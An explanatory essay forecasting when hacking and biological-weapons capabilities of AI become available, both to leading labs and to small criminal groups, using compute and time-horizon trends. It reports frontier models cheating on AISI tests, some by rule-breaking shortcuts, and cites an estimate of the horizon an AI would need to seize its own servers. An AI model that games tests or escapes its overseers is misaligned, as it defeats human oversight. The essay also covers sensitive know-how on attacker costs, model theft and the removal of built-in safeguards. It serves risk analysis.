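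The next step is to estimate how much training compute the capability takes with current methods. Nobody has published that figure for the models that solved Zero Energy, AISI's best-defended range, so this example assumes 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the group's $110,000 buys about 10^23 FLOP on H100s running at half their rated speed. The group needs about 1,000 times as much compute as it can afford.

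The last step is to estimate how fast each curve moves. If N is the compute needed now and algorithmic efficiency improves r-fold a year, the requirement after t years is N / r^t. If A is the compute the actor can afford now, a dollar buys h times as much computing each year, and the budget grows b-fold a year, the actor can afford A × (h × b)^t. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

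years = ln(N / A) / (ln h + ln b + ln r)

If the group's budget stays the same, b is 1 and ln b is zero. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and efficiency tripling each year, the gap closes in 6.91 / (0.34 + 1.10), or about 4.8 years. Counting from December 2026, the group could then train the model in the autumn of 2031. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead, the gap closes in about 3.2 years, and the group could train the model early in 2030.

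The table shows what happens if the assumed requirement is ten times too high or too low.

| Compute needed now | Years if efficiency triples yearly | Years if it improves sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.4 | 4.3 |

A tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by only 1.6 years at the slower growth rate and 1.1 years at the faster one. This tolerance for error is the method's main advantage, because forecasters rarely know the requirement to within a factor of ten.

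But the group can't spend its whole budget on chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, estimates that hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff a quarter to half. If only half of the group's money goes to computing, the gap doubles and the date becomes four to six months later.

### Current growth rates

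*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. It puts growth in AI hardware investment at about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and efficiency growth at three- to sixfold. Multiplying the three rates, using the lower efficiency figure, gives combined growth of about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

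Other estimates of budget growth are higher. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These company totals also cover experiments and serving customers, so the budget for a single training run may be growing at a different rate.

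Budgets like these are weak evidence of what a criminal group would spend, so the table assumes that small actors' budgets stay the same. Scher expected the 20-fold rate for developers catching up with an existing model.

| Actor | Hardware | Budget | Efficiency | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group without access to newer chips | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Small group | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
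| Small group | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Small group catching up with an existing model | 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Leading developer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Leading developer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.2 |

The most detailed published use of the method for smaller actors is *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model with a given capability about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, matching a frontier model that costs $1.5 billion to train in 2026 would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

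CNAS also considers actors who can't get better chips because of export controls. It estimates that matching the same 2026 model would at first cost them over $10 billion, falling to around $50 million by 2030 through better algorithms alone. The $50 million figure looks like a mistake, because algorithmic efficiency that doubles every 8.4 months improves about 52-fold in four years, which would cut $10 billion only to about $190 million. Reaching $50 million would also require better hardware, which the estimate assumes these actors can't get.

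The formula assumes constant growth, which is least realistic for the largest budgets, so CNAS also projected compute for leading developers with spending growth that slows a little each year and hardware improvements that slow from 2027 and stop by 2035. In that projection, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) takes about 3.8 years starting from 2024 and 4.9 years starting from 2030. A forecaster can account for changing rates by adding the natural logarithm of each year's growth factor until the total reaches ln(N / A).

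### Using ranges instead of single numbers

CNAS gives 95% confidence ranges of 1.6 to 2.9 years for its hardware rate and 5.3 to 13 months for its efficiency rate. Closing a 1,000-fold gap takes 3.5 years if both are at the fast end and 7.9 years if both are at the slow end. The two rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so it is better to give each a probability distribution and combine them.

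Researchers usually use simulations to estimate when AI will reach a compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, for example, combined two conflicting estimates of how fast compute for AI was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. It gave the lower one three times as much weight, which produced a middle estimate of 4.1-fold, and added random variation. It also varied the share of each year's training compute that went to the largest model. Its 90% range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 was 103 to 306.

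For the two-curve method, a formula can replace the simulation if the logarithms of the gap and of the growth rate both follow bell curves and are independent. The chance that the curves have met by year T is then:

Φ((gT − G) / √(σG² + σg²T²))

G is the middle estimate of ln(N / A), and g is the middle estimate of ln h + ln b + ln r. σG and σg are the standard deviations of those two quantities, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

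Suppose the central estimate of the gap is 1,000-fold, with an 80% chance that it is between 10-fold and 100,000-fold. The central estimate for efficiency is a sixfold improvement each year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between threefold and twelvefold. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, and the group's budget is fixed. The group then has a 10% chance of being able to afford the model within about 1.1 years, a 50% chance within 3.2 years and a 90% chance within 6.2 years. A forecast that gave only a single date, such as "early 2030", would leave out most of this information.

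About four-fifths of the uncertainty at the middle date comes from the size of the gap, and nearly all of that comes from not knowing how much compute the capability needs. But an error in the growth rate adds up every year, so it matters more when the gap is very large.

The best-known forecast that dates a threshold from compute trends is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might match human abilities. Cotra based several estimates of the compute requirement on biology, such as the computation in a human brain, and took a weighted average. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gap the forecast had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's later figures it grew 10.7-fold. A gap of 10^12 takes about 22 years to close at the first rate and 12 at the second. At the slower rate,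 the requirement would have to be about 300,000 times lower to bring the date forward as much.

Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition. The later estimate was 200%. Cotra had said she had researched this part of the model least. Astral Codex Ten endorses a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that the model should have used distributions instead of single values for inputs like this one. A formal test of how much each input mattered might have shown that this one deserved more work.

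*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the requirement is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. This criticism is stronger for dangerous capabilities that are nearly within reach. If a capability requires a thousand times more compute than is available now, a forecaster who knows the growth rates perfectly but has the requirement wrong by a factor of 100 will still misdate the threshold by two or three years, which is most of the forecast period.

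### Turchin's forecast

Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, applied the two-curve idea to weapons and catastrophe. The first version, published in the journal *Futures* in 2019, left out specific dates because reviewers worried that the dates might encourage governments to pursue AI. *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) restored the dates and updated the argument.

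His "Dangerous AI" could be an AI that acts independently and defeats people in most conflicts, one that speeds up the creation of weapons of mass destruction by several orders of magnitude, or one that a state has combined with its surveillance system and existing weapons. It doesn't have to resemble a human mind, and this broad definition avoids arguments about whether an AI is truly intelligent. But the three versions could arrive at very different times and need very different amounts of compute.

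Turchin argues that dangerous AI becomes possible when AI ability, which is rising, meets a falling curve he calls the computational complexity of human extinction. This is how much problem-solving it would take to find a way to kill everyone. He argues that it falls as people build more powerful tools, including better technology for reading and making DNA. He stresses that a catastrophe needn't follow when the curves meet. Global nuclear war, for example, has been possible for decades without happening.

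The falling curve is useful because it shows how a threat could grow even if AI stops improving. But Turchin never estimates the curve's height or how fast it falls, so he can't calculate where the two curves meet. Instead, he estimates when AI will approach human ability and treats that as the dangerous point. Better tools can also help defenders, and a catastrophe requires materials and physical work as well as a solution on paper.

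For the hardware, he starts from published estimates of the brain's computing speed, which range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of roughly 1 to 30 × 10^16. He argues that planning around the median would leave a 50% chance of being too late, and that it is safer to use the 10th percentile. He therefore chooses 10^16 FLOP/s, but that is the low end of the range for the median, so the 10th percentile could be much lower.

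Ten H100s at full speed reach 10^16 FLOP/s and cost $20 an hour to rent. Turchin recognized that computers had already passed his threshold, since the Summit supercomputer could do 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. His threshold therefore can't be used to predict a future date. He also recognized that individual researchers could rent about as much computing power as the lowest estimates for the brain, and he concluded that algorithms had become the main limit.

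The brain estimate is also a speed, so it covers the compute that running a brain-like AI might take but not the compute for training it. Turchin acknowledges that even a correct model of a human mind would need an extensive education. At 10^16 FLOP/s, 30 years of experience comes to about 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the main training run of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that AISI found comparable to a leading 2025 model on narrow hacking tasks. The match may be a coincidence, since brain estimates vary so widely.

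His dates come from other evidence:

| Evidence | What Turchin takes from it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of neural networks | About 100 trillion parameters, similar to the brain's connections, around 2024 | Size is a poor measure of ability; Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion |
| Surveys of experts | Roughly a 10% to 15% chance of human-level AI by 2030 | The experts see the same trends, so their answers aren't independent evidence |
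| The nuclear arms race | Military-grade AI a few years after a race that began around 2017 | A single historical case |
| Accelerating growth throughout history | Several curves reach infinity around 2030 | One of the researchers he cites thinks the curves indicate a coming slowdown |
| The timing of our own questions about AI | AI research is probably near its end | The answer moves from 2085 to 2025 with one change of assumption |

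Turchin calls these sources partly independent and takes their agreement as support. The last two add little because their results depend heavily on which events or people the forecaster chooses to count.

Turchin's argument for using an early date instead of the median is stronger. As he says, an engineer responsible for a bridge wants to know the earliest time it might collapse, and a government preparing for a dangerous AI is in a similar position. But he isn't consistent about how early the date should be. He proposes acting at a 5% chance, uses 10% for his main claim, and in the 2021 update describes the earliest date as the first few percent of the distribution.

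His individual estimates cluster around 2025, and he widened this to "before 2030" to allow for a few years' error. His forecast was therefore about a 10% chance of Dangerous AI arriving before 2030. This is a reasonable warning but almost impossible to test, since someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen.

### An AI scientist for a few million dollars

A projection from November 2025 applied the two curves to an AI that could give expert advice in every scientific field, including those relevant to biological weapons. It set the compute needed at 10^35 FLOP, which is Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate for matching human scientific writing. To estimate how much compute an actor could afford, it started from 2023 chip prices and assumed that effective compute per dollar would roughly triple each year. It forecast that a leading laboratory could afford the training run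 by the early 2030s, and that the run's cost would fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the 2030s.

To account for physical limits, the projection caps hardware gains at about 250-fold and algorithmic gains at about 10,000-fold, or 2.5 million-fold together. For the final cost to be $5 million, training would have to cost $12.5 trillion before those gains. But at $2 per chip-hour, 10^35 FLOP costs about $110 quadrillion. Even buying H100s for $5,000 each and running them at full speed for five years would cost about $3 quadrillion. Dividing the lower figure by 2.5 million still gives a final cost of more than $1 billion. For comparison, CNAS's slower-growth projection has leading developers reaching the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP around 2035, on a training run costing more than $12 billion.

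Evidence from 2026 suggests a larger error in the opposite direction, because 10^35 FLOP is far too high for much of what the projection describes. If Anthropic spent $40 billion, its current annual rate, entirely on H100 time at the same price, it would get about 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, less than a millionth of 10^35. Better algorithms since 2023, at sixfold a year, would have reduced the requirement from 10^35 to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, which is still some 13,000 times what $40 billion buys.

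Anything current models can do therefore takes far less compute than the projection assumes, and they can already do much of the work in a scientific project. AISI found that by the end of 2025, models were better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. Genewein and colleagues list 2026 results in which AI constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and proposed one for a conjecture about quantum computing. But LabBench results suggest that the best models still often choose the wrong next experiment, so nobody yet knows how much compute an AI needs to run a scientific project by itself.

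At threefold growth a year, each factor of ten in the starting figure moves the projected date by 2.1 years. If expert advice needs a million times less compute than the projection assumed, the date when it would cost a few million dollars moves from the late 2030s to about 2027. So even if the projection's method is sound, its dates could be more than a decade too late for advice, which is the easiest part of the threat to copy.

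### When compute is a poor guide to capability

The formula gives the date when an actor can afford a given amount of compute. The actor will gain the capability on that date only if that amount is enough, which depends on how they use it.

A model's ability can rise a lot without any improvement in its main training run. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Among these models, scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for closed models.

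Running compute complicates both curves. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes how fast frontier AI appears to improve. A test with a low token limit can therefore mislead a forecaster about both the compute required and the rate of progress.

McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder, made a similar point about regulation. According to IT之家, he said that compute tracks frontier progress less well than people expect, and that rules based only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. In the formula, r would then increase over time, and a forecast based on its past value would predict too late a date.

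These problems are worst when forecasting the date a capability first appears. Before any model has the capability, N is a guess. Cost also doesn't hold back the richest developers. The $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends would pay for about 360 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the rental price used here, yet most of its 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP. When such a company reaches a new capability depends mainly on its research and how it divides its compute.

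For a wide-access date, an existing model already has the capability, so its training compute, if known, is an upper bound on N. The efficiency estimates are also more relevant here, because they measure how little compute later developers need to match an existing result. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, and small actors are in fact limited by what they can afford.

The starting figure of 10^26 FLOP might still be too low for a capability that only Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, have. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that these models may have taken more compute than that.

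Wide access could also come sooner than the formula suggests if small models come close enough to large ones in capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that each further increase in compute adds less capability, so developers with small budgets will eventually approach the performance of the leaders. Their model covers text prediction on a fixed type of data, which makes it weaker evidence about hacking. Genewein and colleagues note that in contests such as cyberattack and defense, people may keep needing the best models because their opponents have them.

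### When somebody releases or steals the model

All of these dates assume that the actor trains its own model. The release or theft of a finished model overrides them.

CNAS found that open equivalents took 35 months to appear for AlphaFold, 14 months for GPT-3 and seven months for GPT-3.5. The open models that AISI tested in 2026 trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. The formula gives three to five years for a 1,000-fold gap, so its date for wide access to hacking capability would usually be years too late.

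A forecaster can partly correct this by using the budget of the best-funded developer willing to publish its model. If that developer can afford 10^25 FLOP, about $11 million of computing, the gap is only tenfold, and at the rates in the first example it closes in 1.1 to 1.6 years. Everyone else gets the model when the developer releases it. Built-in safeguards may not delay them much, since CNAS reports that somebody removed those in Meta's Llama 2 with 19 hours of further training.

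Model theft is harder to forecast because it doesn't follow a trend. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the parameters publicly within about a week.

Falling training costs make theft more likely by increasing the number of developers who hold a dangerous model. Suppose each developer has a 3% chance a year of having its model's parameters stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 14% with five developers and about 78% with 50. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, and a flaw in software that all the developers use would break that assumption. The two-curve method can estimate when the number of developers will grow from five to 50, but it can't predict a theft.

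After a theft or release, the actor only has to pay to run the model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Most attacks would cost far less than $1 billion even now. A group could already run Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented chips for about $36 an hour. If a thief published a new model's parameters on the day its training finished, the first-arrival and wide-access dates would be the same for anyone who could pay to run it.

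## Dating a threshold from measured capability, and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasters can also test each new model, fit a trend to the results and extend it to the level of ability that worries them. They don't need to know how much compute the capability takes or how fast algorithms are improving, because the trend already includes the effects of both.

### Extending a trend

If the time horizon of the best models doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is:

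months = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 3 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when models will manage hacking tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon has to grow 53-fold, which is 5.7 doublings. That takes about 27 months if it doubles every 4.7 months and 46 months if it doubles every 8 months. Counting from early 2026, models would reach 160 hours in spring 2028 or around the end of 2029.

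The table gives the wait in months for three targets and four doubling times that researchers have estimated for hacking.

| Doubling time | 40 hours (a week's work) | 160 hours (a month's) | 2,000 hours (a year's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 18 | 27 | 44 |
| 5.7 months | 21 | 33 | 53 |
| 8 months | 30 | 46 | 75 |
| 9.8 months | 37 | 56 | 92 |

If the present horizon is 6 hours instead of 3, every date in a given row comes one doubling time earlier. As with compute trends, an error in the growth rate matters more for distant targets.

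The doubling time may also change. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.7 months, the wait for a 160-hour horizon falls from 27 months to about 21. The horizon would then become infinite after 47 months, so this pattern can't continue for long.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, applies the method to METR's time horizons for software engineering. It refits the trend 10,000 times with different random selections of models, which gives a range of dates for each target. The range reflects differences between models but not errors in METR's choice of tasks. The paper also fits the trend to only the older models and compares its predictions with the scores of later ones. Forecasters of hacking ability could do the same, although a trend that has predicted well so far can still stop holding.

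### How fast hacking ability has grown

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) is an early estimate of the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long an expert would take. It used five existing benchmarks, with tasks ranging from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on six-minute tasks, and the task length at which models had that success rate was doubling about every five months.

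The AI safety company Lyptus Research ran a larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks and help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon at 50% success had grown from 30 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. It had doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

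The two studies roughly agree on the recent rate of growth but not on the level. Extending Peters's trend from June 2025 to early 2026 gives a horizon of about 18 minutes, but Lyptus measured one ten times longer. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, since *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the use of single attempts among the first study's limitations. At a five-month doubling time, a tenfold difference in the starting level moves a forecast by nearly 17 months.

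In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, for both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it lowered its 80% estimate to 4.7 months. It measured that trend from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

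The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would move the date in the worked example by about five months, compared with 19 months for the change between AISI's two estimates. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tests. This is useful support because METR used different tasks, but many of the skills and models were the same.

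AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

### Tests that are too short or too easy

A 160-hour horizon is well beyond what current tests can measure. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* uses a fitting rule from METR that leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. Even if a model reached 160 hours when forecast, neither AISI nor METR could confirm it without much longer tasks.

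Such tasks take a long time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. If the horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, it would have slightly more than doubled over that period. Testers therefore have to design for models well beyond the current ones, or the test may be too easy by the time they finish it.

This seems to have happened with Zero Energy. After OpenAI's models solved the range the first time AISI used it, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so forecasters can't place the result on a time-horizon trend.

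When models succeed on every attempt, testers can still measure speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same success rate on Zero Energy, but the newer model needed less than half the time and money. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, took 15.4 hours and $168.

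### Settings that move the curve

Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use 10 million tokens per task instead of 2 million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated. In the worked example, starting from 10.5 hours instead of 3 would cut the time to reach a 160-hour horizon from 27 months to about 18.

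Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a fixed token limit in tests probably also makes capabilities seem to grow more slowly than they do. An attacker with a valuable target has no reason to stop at the testers' limit.

The scale itself may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 software tasks. How long a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for an AI, but the relationship has a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The same improvement in a model could therefore lengthen its horizon by different amounts, depending on where it starts. The best hacking models passed through this range between 2025 and 2026, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from the scale.

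Cheating by models can also distort the measurements. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models took shortcuts, some of which the rules explicitly prohibited. The measured horizon is too long if testers miss the cheating, but it may be too short if they count every such attempt as a failure, because the model might have completed the task without cheating. Real attackers don't have to follow a test's rules, but a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the test may not work on a real network.

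### What the tests leave out

The worked example treats a simulated task as equivalent to a real one of the same length, which is doubtful for attacks on networks that people defend. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI also turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended.

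Other features could have made the test harder than a real attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or ordinary users, so the models had fewer ways in. AISI also gave them no human help, and a skilled attacker working with the same model might do better.

RAND points out that tests of attacking skill alone leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. An attacker with the same horizon could succeed much less often in 2028 than in 2026 if defenders have fixed more of their software by then. To forecast when attacks will succeed, a forecaster would also need the trend in how difficult real targets are to attack, which nobody has measured.

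It is also unclear which horizon counts as dangerous. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reports a poll of ten workshop participants. They estimated the horizon an AI would need to take control of the servers it runs on, in a data center secured against state-sponsored hackers. Their estimate was roughly 3,000 hours of work by a five-person team of top professionals. If the five people's hours add up, that is 15,000 hours. Growing from 3 hours to 15,000 would take nearly five years at a 4.7-month doubling time.

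Criminals can do damage with much less capable AI. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to publicly available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. AI has already passed the threshold for attacks on badly maintained networks, so a forecast of when it will complete 160-hour tasks would date that threshold years too late.

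### The state of hacking in December 2026

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results the same day, December 1, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the country's basic security standards. It expected that defenders could usually detect such attacks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

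The agency's view of the danger has changed so quickly that it considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. But the evidence of actual harm is weaker than that of capability. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping to find a surge of flaws at the time, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

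### Scoring the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gave numbers and dates. Dean predicted that the best model at a leading US company, released or not, would solve 80% of the hacking exercises in Cybench by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026. Dean allowed the model ten attempts at each exercise, as long as it cost no more than paying people to do the same work.

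The first prediction was close, since GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 74% in CAISI's tests. The second prediction was too late. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. Dean expected this to take 20 months from publication, but it took at most 12, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and must have had it internally for some time before that.

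Mythos Preview probably also met Dean's condition on cost. The fastest human team took 25 hours to complete the longest Cybench task. For comparison, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the time a top five-person team would need for tasks on which AI succeeds half the time. He estimated it from Cybench, but divided the result by five because competition exercises are clearly specified and always have a solution. A model that could solve even the 25-hour exercise would therefore have a horizon of 5 hours on ordinary hacking tasks. Dean expected AI to reach a 5-hour horizon in December 2026. By this conversion, it did so about eight months early.

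The Last Ones, a network attack that would take one expert 20 hours, offers a rough check. Five people working for 5 hours do slightly more labor than that, 25 hours in total. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing the attack more than half the time, but success on a single network doesn't establish that the model would succeed at half of all hacking tasks of that length.

The boldest part of the forecast is still to come:

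| Date | Forecast horizon for a five-person team | Implied doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | About 2 weeks |

Dean's forecast roughly extends the existing trend until the end of 2026. After that, it assumes that AI takes over most AI research and makes progress much faster. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 4.7 months from 5 hours in December 2026, it would reach only about 29 hours a year later. Dean's success with Cybench is good evidence for extending the trend, but little evidence for the assumed acceleration.

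### Scoring two forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about AI and biological risk. It asked them when AI would match a top team of virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, and most of the experts expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, appeared to have reached that level before the institute published the survey that summer, which would make those experts' dates at least five years too late.

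Survey respondents also estimated how much such an AI would increase the danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matched the top team. Superforecasters expected a smaller increase, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Nobody can score these estimates yet, because even at a 1.5% annual risk, decades would most likely pass without a catastrophe.

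The written test may also have been a poor measure of practical danger, since the leading models of mid-2025 didn't significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The experts were badly wrong about when AI would pass the test, but they might have made a more accurate forecast about laboratory work.

Another 2025 forecast gave median dates for when AI could help people acquire known biological weapons or develop new ones. Its author thought AI could already help experts acquire known weapons, and expected it to be able to help novices do so by late 2025. The author expected AI to be able to help experts develop new weapons by late 2026 and novices by early 2028.

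The prediction for late 2025 is hard to score, because studies of novices in the laboratory have mixed results and none shows whether a novice could complete a whole weapons project. The prediction for late 2026 is due now, and no public evidence shows that AI has helped anyone develop a new biological weapon. AI may be able to help even without such evidence, because governments and companies have good reasons to keep it secret and few people would attempt the work.

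The late-2026 date came partly from METR's software trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and if that doubled every four months, models would succeed half the time on 8-hour tasks by about April 2026. Reaching an 80% success rate would take roughly two more doublings, until December 2026. The forecast then assumed that an AI this reliable on expert tasks could help develop new weapons. METR's later rule on horizons above 16 hours suggests that the software part of the forecast was not too optimistic. The assumption about biology is the weak part, as the author acknowledged, because success at programming is poor evidence of success with living organisms.

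### What the scores suggest

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: AI solves all of Cybench | December 2026 | Mythos Preview did so, April 2026 | At least 8 months late |
| Dean: 5-hour hacking horizon for a five-person team | December 2026 | Probably reached in spring 2026 | Roughly 7 or 8 months late |
| Survey: AI matches a top virology team on a test | After 2030 | o3 appeared to, April 2025 | At least 5 years late |
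| AI helps novices acquire known biological weapons | Late 2025 | Mixed evidence | Unknown |
| AI helps experts develop new biological weapons | Late 2026 | No public evidence by December 2026 | Unknown |

The three forecasts with clear outcomes were all about test performance, and all gave dates that were too late. A forecaster could reasonably make similar predictions a few months earlier, but three cases are too few to calculate a correction. Some forecasts of computing power have been too early, such as the table of safe RSA key sizes. Turchin's 10% chance of dangerous AI before 2030 can't be scored yet.

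Dean, who extrapolated from measured scores, was wrong by months, while the experts who relied more on judgment were wrong by years. This may be partly because hacking had a public benchmark with a visible trend, whereas the virology test was new. Nobody can score the predictions about whether AI "can help" someone, because they leave out how often the person must succeed and who will run the trial. A better forecast would specify the test, the success rate, the token budget and the date when someone will check the result.

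### Using both methods together

Capability trends are better for first-arrival dates, because testers can measure the leading models directly. Compute trends are better for estimating when a smaller actor could train a matching model. The actor gets access by whichever route opens first:

wide-access date = first-arrival date + shortest wait among release, theft and own training

Suppose a model first reaches a 160-hour hacking horizon in spring 2028, as in the faster version of the worked example. At that point, a criminal group with a fixed budget can afford only a thousandth of the compute used to train it.

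| Route to the same capability | Wait after first arrival | Wide-access date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases an open model after the usual lag | 4 to 7 months | Late 2028 |
| The group trains a model, with efficiency improving 20-fold a year | About 2 years | Spring 2030 |
| The group trains a model, with efficiency improving 3- to 6-fold a year | 3.2 to 4.8 years | Mid-2031 to early 2033 |

The open release comes more than a year before the compute dates. Those dates matter mainly if developers stop publishing their strongest models or successfully remove the models' hacking skills. In that case, the dates can be used to estimate how long those decisions could delay the group, provided nobody steals a model.

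Many security professionals expect AI models to be stolen. Dean reports that 21 of 27 participants at a November 2024 workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's model before 2030. A government that stole one would probably keep it secret, so the theft wouldn't necessarily give criminals access.

The lag between closed and open models can also be used to check the compute formula. Lyptus estimates the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer can make up only a twofold difference in compute in that time. If efficiency improves 20-fold a year, it can make up a fivefold difference. If open developers have been closing gaps larger than fivefold, even the dates the formula gives with 20-fold efficiency gains are too late.

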